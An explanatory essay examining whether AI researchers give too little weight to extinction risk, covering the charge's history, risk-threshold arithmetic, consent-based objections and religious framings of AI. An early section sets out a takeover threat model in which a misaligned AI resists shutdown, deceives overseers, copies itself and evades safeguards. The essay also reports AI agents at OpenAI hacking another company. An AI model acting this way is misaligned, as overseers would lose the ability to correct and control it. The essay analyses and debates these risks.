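# Do AI researchers give too little weight to the risk of human extinction?

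## The charge against AI researchers and where it came from

For at least 25 years, critics of artificial intelligence (AI) have accused the people who build it of caring too little about whether it might kill everyone. The strongest version of the charge is that AI researchers are driven by an almost religious zeal to create machines that surpass humans at every kind of thinking, and that they care less about humanity's survival, or don't care about it at all. It also holds that some of them would be content to see machines replace humanity.

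The standard answer is that researchers work on AI because the problems fascinate them and they expect large benefits from solving them, and that many of them do worry about the danger. In *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?*, a post for readers outside the field, Daniel_Eth (2023) lists seven reasons why a worried researcher might carry on. They include love of science, hope of benefits, the belief that the technology will arrive whoever builds it, and the fact that a given person's research may not be risky.

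People on both sides use "AI", "extinction" and "AI researchers" loosely, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from that.

### Superhuman AI and the loss of control

The dispute is about superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Older texts use "strong AI", "artilect" or "superintelligence" for much the same idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Wikipedia, defines superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". The warnings that made news in 2026 concern systems of this kind that companies expect to build. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), nobody was calling present AI an imminent high-level threat.

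The usual account of how such a system would come about goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that once people had built one "ultraintelligent" machine, they would never have to invent anything again because the machine could do it for them. The writer Vernor Vinge took up the argument in 1983, and the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman traces today's extinction warnings to Vinge (Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which people design an AI that can improve its own design, the improved version is better at making further improvements, and each round comes faster than the last.

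Extinction means the death of all humans. Disempowerment means a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. People could survive it, even comfortably, but be unable to change anything important. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment (making an AI's aims match what people intend) at the AI company OpenAI, distinguished between the two in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently, and he added that if this happens, "most people could die". He presents those deaths as a possibility, and they would still fall short of extinction.

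Surveys tend to ask about extinction and permanent disempowerment together. The best-known one, by the research group AI Impacts, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who answers 5% may have had mostly disempowerment in mind. News reports can be even less precise. Axios listed the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% estimate for extinction alongside a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, but Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly".

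The argument that such a system could escape control and kill people starts from how companies make AI. They train a system until it behaves well in tests, but they have no reliable way to set its aims. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, says that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". So a system may end up with an aim somewhat different from the one its makers wanted. Nearly any aim is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on and has more money and computing power, so even without malice it has a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. People can notice and correct this as long as they are more capable than the system. A system more capable than its overseers could deceive them, copy itself to other machines and evade their safeguards. If AI is by then improving AI, the gap could widen faster than anyone can follow.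 Humans would then be an obstacle, since they might switch the system off or build a rival, and it could kill them with an engineered disease or by seizing the infrastructure they need to survive.

Critics question every step. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reply that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world, which gives people a chance to stop it. Klainerman disputes the self-improvement step. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, improved within a learning framework that humans had designed, and he thinks that improving parts of a system under human direction is radically different from a self-sustaining process.

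Some evidence now supports the early steps of the argument. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. That is good evidence that an AI system may choose means nobody authorised, but much weaker evidence that a system could defeat every human effort to stop it. A researcher who knows the whole argument and rejects it at one of these steps may be mistaken without being indifferent to human life.

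### Who the "AI researchers" are

The word "researchers" covers people with very different jobs. Field researchers publish in AI and machine learning, and most of them do not build the most capable systems. These are the people surveys reach. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 authors from six publication venues and received 2,778 responses. Who belongs in this group is also disputed. None of the six venues specialises in AI ethics, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained about the choice of venues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only about a tenth of the respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

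An anonymous commenter under Daniel_Eth's post compared the term "AI researcher" to an imagined world in which "energy researcher" was the only term for people who study chemical reactions, develop solar panels or find new ways to extract oil. A solar engineer who warned about climate change would then look like a hypocrite, an energy researcher denouncing energy research. The commenter thought most AI researchers are in the solar engineer's position. Someone who designs a programming language for statistics can publish at the same conference as someone who connects a large language model to machinery.

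Frontier staff are the researchers and engineers at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The public knows their views largely from individuals who speak up. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios. NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, said many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Neither statement is based on a count, and both men worked on making AI safe, so they probably heard more about the danger than most of their colleagues.

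Company executives decide what to build and how fast. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the one-sentence public statement of 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some company founders had given similar warnings for years. In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the probability of human extinction from badly made AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, reproduces the interview. Executives also have a financial interest in what the public believes, and critics suspect them of talking up the danger to raise their companies' valuations or to attract regulation that would keep smaller rivals out.

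People often use evidence about one of these groups as evidence about another. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Nolan then called this close to the 10% that the typical respondent gave in AI Impacts' 2022 survey when asked about losing control of advanced AI. But those respondents were authors from two academic conferences, and their question counted disempowerment together with extinction and set no ten-year limit. Critics can just as easily make the reverse mistake by taking a chief executive's ambitions as proof of what an ordinary professor of machine learning wants.

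### From Bill Joy's essay to 2026

The best-known early version of the charge came from inside the computer industry. In April 2000, the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the large computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy dated his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that humans would become robots or fuse with them. He then read the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to succeed humanity through the market, with robotic industries competing for matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live. Joy took these ideas to his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

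Joy thought that scientists "in the rapture of discovery" commonly fail to see what their inventions will do. He did not think his colleagues wicked, and he included himself in the criticism, since his own work might supply the tools for a technology that replaces the human species. His main parallel was the atomic bomb, which the physicists at Los Alamos kept building after the surrender of Germany, the enemy they had feared. He also put the charge in religious terms, calling the truth that science seeks "a dangerous substitute for God" if it is likely to lead to extinction. People who knew about the dangers seemed to him "strangely silent" or told him that none of this was new.

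Joy acknowledged the promised benefits, including cures for most diseases and much longer lives, but still called for "relinquishment", meaning that researchers should give up certain kinds of knowledge, much as the United States had given up biological weapons. In a newspaper report that October in *Manifest Technology*, Dixon (2000) called the essay controversial and read it as a challenge to technologists to consider the morality of their work. The essay is thin evidence about researchers in general, because it draws on a few books and on conversations with prominent friends, and it covers genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robotics.

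Later critics often cited the AI researcher Hugo de Garis and the Google co-founder Larry Page as examples of people who would let machines succeed humanity. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared the hopes of robotics and AI researchers with religious visions of the end of the world.

The harshest form of the charge came in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, when the psychologist Geoffrey Miller commented on Daniel_Eth's post. Miller was responding to the last of the seven reasons, the belief that human-level AI is worth having even if it causes human extinction. He wrote that a "significant minority" of AI researchers see extinction as a benefit so long as digital intelligences flourish afterwards, and he accused them of putting a "quasi-religious gloss" on the end of the species. When another commenter asked for a source, Miller pointed to a few examples in the full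 version of the post and to Twitter accounts associated with "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. A third participant had the same impression of e/acc but hoped it was satire.

So Miller had grounds for saying that some people hold this view, but not for how large he said the group was. A Twitter account that cheers for machine succession also may not belong to an AI researcher. The partisan press made the claim even less precise. *The Tech Giants Whose GOAL Is Human Extinction*, an article in the John Birch Society magazine The New American, suggested that "religion" may be the better word for the movement behind AI, but the passages it offered as proof come from the philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom, who were writing about transforming humanity.

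The dispute revived in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Axios wrote that millions of people began to ask why companies are racing towards a technology that its own builders think could destroy humanity.

### Four claims inside one charge

Between them, Joy, Miller and the critics of 2026 made at least four different accusations, any of which could be true of one researcher and false of another.

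1. AI researchers treat the work as a religion. Klainerman makes a mild version of this claim when he says that people in AI see superintelligence as a "Holy Grail". It concerns how they hold their beliefs, and it does not settle what they want for humanity: the future that Kurzweil preached was one in which people live almost for ever.

2. They do not value human survival. This is a claim about what researchers want. A person who would welcome replacement by machines could judge the odds of extinction accurately and feel no religious fervour whatever.

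3. They put the probability of extinction too low. A researcher who loves her children and wants humanity to last could still make this mistake. Whether it is a mistake depends on how large the risk really is, and if Klainerman's doubts about self-improvement are sound, the researchers who signed the 2023 statement may have erred towards too much worry.

4. They see the risk and build anyway. This is a claim about conduct, and it fits badly with the complaint about low estimates: each time someone at an AI company names a high probability, it becomes harder to say that this person underestimates the danger and easier to ask why the work goes on. Some have an answer, such as the belief that superhuman AI is coming regardless and will go better with careful people in the room.

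## What it means to underweight a risk

To underweight a risk is to give it less weight in a decision than its probability and its harm to everyone affected warrant. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) gives an example in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. You are in the back of a taxi with two members of your family when the bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Even if he jumps and lands safely, he has underweighted the risk, because saving five minutes isn't worth a 1% chance of four deaths. He may be willing to risk his own life, but he also has to weigh the danger to his three passengers.

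A driver who hasn't noticed the bridge lifting is ignorant of the risk rather than underweighting it. American criminal law makes a similar distinction. Under the *Model Penal Code*, which many states have used as a model for their own laws, a person is negligent when he should be aware of a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and reckless when he consciously disregards one. Recklessness must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Underweighting is broader than recklessness, since it includes slight cases and people who don't realise they are doing it. Knowingly taking a grave risk isn't always reckless, either. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* gives surgery as an example of a substantial risk that someone may take for a proper purpose. Häggström concludes that the heads of the leading AI companies aren't ignorant of the risk, because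 they have publicly warned about it themselves.

Malice is different again. A malicious person wants the deaths, whereas someone who underweights a risk may dread them.

Underweighting is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement because both can lead to the same behavior. A researcher who has studied the argument for extinction and puts the risk at 0.1% will keep working, and so will a colleague who suspects the risk is 30% but tries not to think about it. The first researcher underweights the risk only if the evidence warrants a higher estimate, and the evidence is thin enough that careful people reach very different estimates.

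### The risk threshold

Even careful people accept some risk of catastrophe. Häggström points out that crossing a street could conceivably set off a chain of events that ends in global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. So a person deciding whether to build superhuman AI needs to know how much risk is too much.

Suppose that superhuman AI either goes well or kills everyone. Let p be the probability that it kills everyone, b what a person gains if it goes well, and V what the person loses if it doesn't. Building brings an expected gain of (1 − p)b and an expected loss of pV, so the person should build only if

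(1 − p)b ≥ pV.

Rearranging gives b ≥ p(b + V). The highest risk the person should accept, the risk threshold, is therefore

p* = b/(b + V).

If V is 1 for everybody, b is a fraction of what each person would lose by extinction. A researcher might expect a gain of 0.25, because success would bring her money, standing and the satisfaction of having solved the problem, on top of any new medicines. Her threshold would be 0.25/1.25, or 20%. An outsider who expects a slightly better life, worth 0.02, would have a threshold of 0.02/1.02, or about 2%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

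Suppose both of them put the risk at 10%. The researcher weighs an expected gain of 0.225 against an expected loss of 0.1 and wants to build. The outsider weighs an expected gain of 0.018 against the same loss and wants her to stop. Since they agree about the odds and both value their lives, the outsider would be wrong to conclude that the researcher has a death wish or secretly thinks the risk is 1%.

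A person's threshold can also rise because extinction seems a smaller loss. Some people think that machines that outlived humanity would carry on part of what makes the human future valuable. If s is the fraction of that value they would carry on, the loss from extinction is (1 − s)V. If the outsider came to believe that s is 0.9, his loss would shrink to 0.1 and his threshold would rise to 0.02/0.12, or about 17%. He would now favour building at a risk of 10%, though neither the odds nor his expected gain has changed. If he believed that s is 1, he would see no loss in extinction and would accept any level of risk.

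At least one AI researcher has published a threshold. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), written while he was working at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines someone's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He writes that his own "might be as high as 0.02". By the formula, a threshold of 0.02 would mean that he considers the catastrophe about 49 times as bad as learning the answers would be good. An early commenter under the post called his position inconsistent, not seeing how anyone could reasonably put the probability of doom below 30%. The commenter was disputing Aaronson's estimate of p. The commenter could accuse him of underweighting the risk if he agreed on 30%, kept his 2% threshold and still supported the work.

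A threshold has to cover AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it separately to each new model, because the risks add up. If every release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would have slightly less than a 50% chance of surviving 35 of them.

Estimates of the real gains and losses have produced very different thresholds for acceptable risk. One version of the model in economist Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) gives about 4% for cautious people, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives 97% by comparing 40 remaining years of life with 1,400.

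### The cost to everyone else

The researcher and the outsider each counted only their own gains and losses. For the researcher, a 10% risk of extinction is an expected loss of a tenth of one life, averaged over all the ways things might turn out. This is the risk's private cost. Its social cost is the expected loss for everyone alive, which is 830 million of about 8.3 billion lives.

The benefits reduce the total loss but fall far short of cancelling it. At a risk of 10%, the researcher has a net gain of 0.125 of a life, while an outsider has a net loss of 0.082. If nearly everyone is like the outsider, humanity has a net loss equivalent to about 680 million lives. A hundred thousand researchers who each gained as much as she does would add back only 12,500, so the threshold for humanity stays at about 2%.

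AI developers won't always have the highest private thresholds. Someone dying of a disease that only superhuman AI could cure may rationally accept a far greater risk than a healthy young engineer would. The mistake is to apply a private threshold to a gamble with other people's lives. Jones worries that AI entrepreneurs might do this, since they may tolerate more risk than the average person and so take gambles that the average person would refuse.

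Governments can make the same mistake. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers when to launch a superhuman system if waiting makes it safer but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war. Suppose the risk from launching falls by 10% a year and the other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. The best time to launch is when the risk from launching has fallen to about 1%. A government has more to fear from waiting, because a war could destroy it without ending humanity. If it puts its own chance of being destroyed at 1% a year, then by the same calculation it would launch when the risk was still about 9%. Binder concludes that safety researchers may increase the risk of extinction if they publish a technique that makes a system safe enough to tempt a self-interested actor but still too dangerous for humanity as a whole.

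Private and social interests differ most when one person decides whether to leave a job. Suppose a researcher's resignation would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. That would save 8,300 lives in expectation. It would also raise her own chance of survival by one in a million, which is worth about 21 minutes of life to her if she has 40 years left. In exchange, she would give up her career. She could understand the odds, value her own life, and still refuse, because nearly all the benefit would go to other people. In real cases the effect is less certain, since the company might replace her with someone less careful, which could raise the risk.

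### How a researcher can go wrong

Suppose the evidence supports a 10% risk of extinction and, counting everyone's gains and losses, building AI is justified only if the risk is below 2%. Then nobody should build it. One researcher does so because she thinks the risk is 1%, and her decision would be sound if she were right. A second judges the risk correctly but puts too low a value on what humanity would lose, perhaps because he thinks machines would make up for nine-tenths of it. Whether his value really is too low is an ethical dispute that better evidence about AI won't settle. A third judges the risk correctly and wants very much to live, but she leaves out other people's losses and applies her private threshold of 20%. A fourth does the whole calculation correctly and concludes that the company should stop, but keeps working there because the pay is good and the work is interesting.

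A safety researcher who stays because she believes that her presence lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9% is acting consistently with her own figures. Someone can also make a bad decision to build without underweighting the risk, if she greatly overestimates the benefits.

Surveys that ask researchers for a probability can reveal only the first kind of error, misjudging the odds. An answer of 10% doesn't show how much other people's deaths count in a researcher's decisions.

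### Objections to expected value

The threshold formula uses expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. Many philosophers doubt that anyone should use expected value to make decisions about human extinction.

One complaint is that people invent the probabilities. In professional risk analysis, according to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, a probability is an objective frequency or propensity and not merely a degree of belief. Superhuman AI has never caused human extinction, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson makes fun of the way people fill this gap. He says he reached his own 2% probability of doom by taking the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the roughly 50% that some of his friends might consider sane and the roughly 0.1% that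 the rest might, so that both camps would sneer at him equally. The figures for b and V are no better supported.

A rough estimate of the risk is sometimes enough. If the threshold is 2%, estimates of 5% and 50% lead to the same conclusion. But if the threshold is 20% and reasonable estimates range from 0.1% to 50%, a critic can't use the formula to show that anyone is underweighting the risk.

Physicists faced a similar problem in 1945, when they feared that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them looked into it and thought it very unlikely, and the test went ahead, though in their report they still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also argues without a precise estimate, appealing to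 the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should hold back from something that might do irreversible harm even when they can't prove that it will. The paper objects that people debate how to make generally intelligent machines safe without asking whether to build them at all.

Caution can also do harm, and a precautionary rule based only on the danger of acting can underweight the danger of holding back. Aaronson gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. He argues that the activists, who were sure they were saving the world, made nuclear plants ever more expensive, which forced a greater reliance on fossil fuels and so helped to bring about the climate crisis.

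Expected value also gives strange results when a tiny probability is multiplied by enormous stakes. The classic example is Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Häggström calculates that releasing an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means an average loss of 8,000 lives. He takes that number seriously but won't call the release forbidden because of it alone. The average loss is far larger if future generations count too. One estimate puts them at ten million billion people, which raises it to 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

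None of this justifies building at a risk of 10%, which is not a tiny probability, but it is a better objection to the resignation example. Suppose that by leaving, the researcher would lose something worth a thousandth as much to her as her life. By expected value she should resign even to lower the risk by one in a trillion, because that saves 0.0083 lives on average, and few people would give up a career on those grounds. But a small share of a large danger is different from a remote danger. If 10,000 resignations each lowered the risk by one in a million, together they would lower it by a full percentage point. If all 10,000 researchers stayed because each considered her own share negligible, that percentage point of risk would remain.

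The deepest objection is that people have a right not to be put at risk without their consent. *Risk Ethics* notes that a utilitarian calculation makes no moral distinction between exposing yourself to a danger for some advantage and exposing someone else to it for the same purpose. Yet most people see a large difference. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping victim. The gun doesn't fire and the victim never finds out, but the man has still violated the victim's rights, and no amount of enjoyment could justify it.

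It is hard to say exactly what this right covers. A right against every risk would forbid making toast, since a toaster might start a fire that kills a neighbour. Limiting the right to risks above some level doesn't work either. If the man picks at random from a large enough pile of revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, the chance of a death falls below any limit, but pulling the trigger is still outrageous. These puzzles are about tiny risks, whereas a 10% risk of extinction gives every person on Earth a 10% chance of being killed, not far below the one in six of ordinary Russian roulette.

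Someone who defends building superhuman AI can answer that strong enough reasons override a right. In an argument Smith discusses, the philosopher David McCarthy holds that you may take someone else's medicine without asking if you will otherwise die. Curing most diseases might also be a strong enough reason. Bostrom compares launching superhuman AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, but surgeons normally get the patient's consent, and nobody has asked the world's 8.3 billion people for theirs.

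Nobody could get everyone's consent, either. Häggström concedes that no large engineering project could go ahead if every person had a veto, so he settles for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electricity and cars, and by what right anyone would now take AI away from the people who want it. The comparison works for chatbots, but it is much weaker for a system that might kill everyone, because nobody would then be left to regulate it the way people regulated cars after disliking what they did to cities.

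A critic can make the charge without using expected value or estimating b, by saying that researchers are helping to impose a serious risk on people who never agreed to it. This version still requires p to be more than negligible, so it does not apply to a researcher who has good grounds for thinking the danger remote. It also shifts much of the blame from individual researchers, who cannot ask the world's permission, to the companies and governments that could ask and have not.

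## Whether the pursuit of superhuman AI is like a religion

Joy, Miller and other critics describe AI researchers in religious terms. A researcher might deserve such a description for any of these reasons:

- She expects AI to save people from suffering or death.
- She thinks the present age is about to end and a completely different one will follow.
- She reveres the machine she hopes to build.
- She feels a duty to build it that outweighs ordinary costs, including danger to other people.
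- She holds beliefs about AI that no evidence could change.

Someone can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the rest. A researcher who expects AI to cure ageing might be keener than most to cancel a dangerous experiment, since she thinks she has centuries of life to lose. The overriding duty and the unshakeable beliefs are the most relevant to whether researchers give the risk too little weight. Someone who believes a duty outweighs every possible harm will not accept any level of risk as a reason to stop, and someone whose beliefs are unshakeable will keep the same estimate of the risk whatever the evidence.

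Scholars of religion often use a wider definition. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, borrows one from the historian David Chidester, who defines religion as the way people work out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. By that definition, almost anyone who thinks hard about superhuman AI is doing something religious, even an official drafting a law against it. The definition may suit historians, but it is far too wide to use in accusing AI researchers of treating their work as a religion.

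### Geraci's comparison

Geraci has made the most detailed case for the resemblance to religion. He came to it partly by luck. In the Hunger for Wholeness interview *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, he recalls choosing robotics for a dissertation on religion, science and art because he thought robots were cool, then finding that roboticists were writing about immortality and the resurrection of the dead.

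He compared ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing with popular science. The ancient texts included the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul and the Jewish works 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. The popular science was mainly two books by Moravec (*Mind Children* and *Robot*) and two by Kurzweil (*The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*). He also drew on the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the engineer Kevin Warwick, de Garis and the writer David Levy.

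In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds three elements in the ancient writing: alienation from the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds a counterpart to each in the popular books.

Moravec and Kurzweil blame biological bodies for making people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, much as the ancient believer blames suffering on the evil that rules the world. They expect evolution, continued by technology, to produce a virtual world full of vast intelligences, just as the believer expects God to defeat evil soon and found a perfect kingdom. They offer "uploading", which means copying the pattern of a person's mind into a machine, instead of the glorified bodies that God gives the righteous. They suggest that even the dead may return, as simulations detailed enough to count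 as the same people.

The ancient writers also thought that God had settled the outcome in advance. Similarly, Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" holds that orderly systems such as human culture must progress exponentially. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add a parallel in the order of events. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys the old world. In the AI version, technology creates a paradise on Earth before machines displace biological life.

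Geraci concludes that the robotics authors took their hopes from a culture shaped by Christianity, although nearly all of them reject its God. To show that other outlooks are possible, he points to Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories brought in their first robots and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. But Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion, and people can dislike the prospect of death without any Christian influence. Some of the resemblance is also very general, since a campaign to eradicate malaria also starts from bodily suffering and looks forward to a better world. Moravec and Kurzweil are unusual because they expect resurrection, immortality and guaranteed success.

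Even Geraci's chosen authors don't all fit. Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Prisco (2010), in *Book Review*, writes as a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and lifespans. He cheerfully accepts the religious label, and recalls joining a transhumanist mailing list in the late 1990s and thinking, "this is a powerful new religion for the new millennium". He believes the other members would have thrown him out if he had written that. But he rejects the claim that transhumanists despise the body. He considers his own body a good machine, though he thinks engineers could build a better one.

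### What working researchers made of it

Geraci writes that Western robotics research mostly "does not and cannot depend upon" the religious promises, since nobody needs to believe in uploading to build a firefighting robot. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, though many of the older staff had read *Mind Children* and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction.

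Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts, partly through the website robots.net, and found that 30% had read at least one of the books. That is a large readership, but hobbyists who answer an online survey aren't a sample of AI researchers, and people can read Kurzweil without believing him. Geraci thought faith in the "Singularity", the moment when machine intelligence rapidly overtakes ours, was more common in AI than in robotics. He based this partly on the impression of the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who hadn't counted the books but said that computer science departments were as full of Singularity books as evangelical bookshops are of pictures of the Rapture.

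Geraci's best evidence about experts supports the opposite conclusion. In June 2008, *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine with a circulation of more than 385,000, published a special report on the Singularity. Geraci treats the report as proof that engineers took the movement seriously. Yet most of the contributors thought that a computer equal to the human brain was possible in principle but centuries away, and only two essays defended the Singularity. Many more experts now expect human-level machines soon, but a decade of progress in AI can explain that change without Kurzweil's influence.

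Geraci's case is stronger for the people who pay for research. *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) makes the broad claim that these hopes promote public and private funding for robotics and AI. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill, and William Bainbridge, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, helped found a group that aimed to make uploading possible. Google helped pay for Kurzweil's Singularity University, which received more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places on its first graduate course. It is hard to tell how much money would have come anyway. Still, a vision of immortality can affect which projects get funded even if the engineers who work on them think it is nonsense.

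### Faith, money and metaphor

In *The Religion of Technology*, the historian David Noble traced the religious roots of Western technology to the ninth century, when Christians came to connect the practical arts with redemption. He followed this connection through Isaac Newton to the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Noble gave AI a chapter called "The Immortal Mind", alongside chapters on atomic weapons, space exploration and genetic engineering. He thought religious hopes had driven Western technology for a thousand years and had, by his own time, made it a threat.

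Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"* argues instead that people wanted better tools for ordinary reasons and justified them afterwards in whatever terms their culture respected. In Christian Europe that meant showing that true religion approved of the tools, because an inventor who didn't might be suspected of worldliness or even magic. If the reviewer is right, religious talk about a technology is better evidence of what the inventor's audience respected than of why he built it.

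Today's AI companies pose the same problem. The news agency AP (2025) collected examples of religious language from the technology industry. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had called his company's technology a "magic intelligence in the sky". The investor Peter Thiel had argued that AI could help to bring about the Antichrist. Geraci told the agency that what was once very weird "is kind of everywhere", but that twenty years earlier the fantasy hadn't made much money, whereas now "there's a financial incentive to Sam Altman saying AGI is right around the corner". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's usual term for AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.) Geraci suspects that money isn't the only motive, and that people who have given up ordinary religion are looking for transcendence elsewhere. A sales pitch and a sincere hope can sound identical,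 so we can't tell from quotations alone which one an executive is expressing.

Much of the language is also plainly metaphorical. When Hinton said of AI that "It really is godlike", he was warning people about its power. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, mocked his competitors by saying that they talk as if they were creating God. Moravec filled his 1999 book with biblical allusions. Geraci told Hunger for Wholeness that Moravec did so on purpose but probably didn't think of himself as religious.

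A few people mean the comparison literally. When AP asked Kurzweil whether AI was his religion, he eventually said "Yes". Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars at Google, founded a church called Way of the Future to bring about and worship a godhead based on AI. He closed it a few years later and announced in 2023 that he was reviving it. These two examples are weak evidence of what the thousands of people who publish in machine learning believe.

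### The same label for people who warn of extinction

People who fear superhuman AI get called religious too. The newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective quotes the economist Tyler Cowen as saying that some talk of AI risk is best understood as "a particular kind of religious discourse in a secular age". The newsletter turns the label back on the sceptics, speculating that people who deny the danger believe, deep down, that human brains are magic and our rule over the planet is guaranteed. That is a guess about motives, and it doesn't fit the sceptics who give technical reasons. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, doubts that an AI could easily make a species-killing virus because the ingredients have to be combined in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right surroundings.

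Xing was speaking in a CNN report that Scripps News carried in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. In the same report, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a more precise objection: "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments." A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false.

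Her objection works well against the argument that an AI's methods would be beyond human imagination, because no obstacle that a human can name will ever count against such an AI. For example, Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet, which makes it harder for an AI to seize the weapons. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers that the AI he fears wouldn't need our weapons because it could make its own, or something more advanced. Xing calls this answer "handwaving".

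The argument that AI will cause human extinction has steps that people can test before any extinction happens. For example, engineers might find a reliable way to set an AI's aims, or AI systems might turn out to be poor at improving themselves without human help. Someone who would lower their estimate of the risk in either case is treating their belief as a scientific one. Confident denial is no easier to test, since only extinction could refute the claim that AI will never kill everyone, and nobody would survive to observe it.

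Other critics argue from the resemblance between predictions about AI and older predictions of the end of the world. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a pattern common to many such predictions: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot fits both the hopes and the fears about AI into this pattern, with the researcher who makes AI safe as the rescuer, and concludes that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy". That conclusion doesn't follow from the resemblance. Thelot's own example of a non-religious rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and an asteroid on course for Earth would be no less dangerous because it fit the pattern.

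Geraci makes a better argument, from the historical record, in *Engineering Prophecies*. He says that the parallels with religion cast doubt on immortal robot bodies and transcendent machines, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. These failures are a good reason to distrust a prophet's confidence, but they are weaker evidence against extinction than against paradise. People would have noticed if a promised paradise had arrived, but nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so any list of past extinction predictions can contain only failures.

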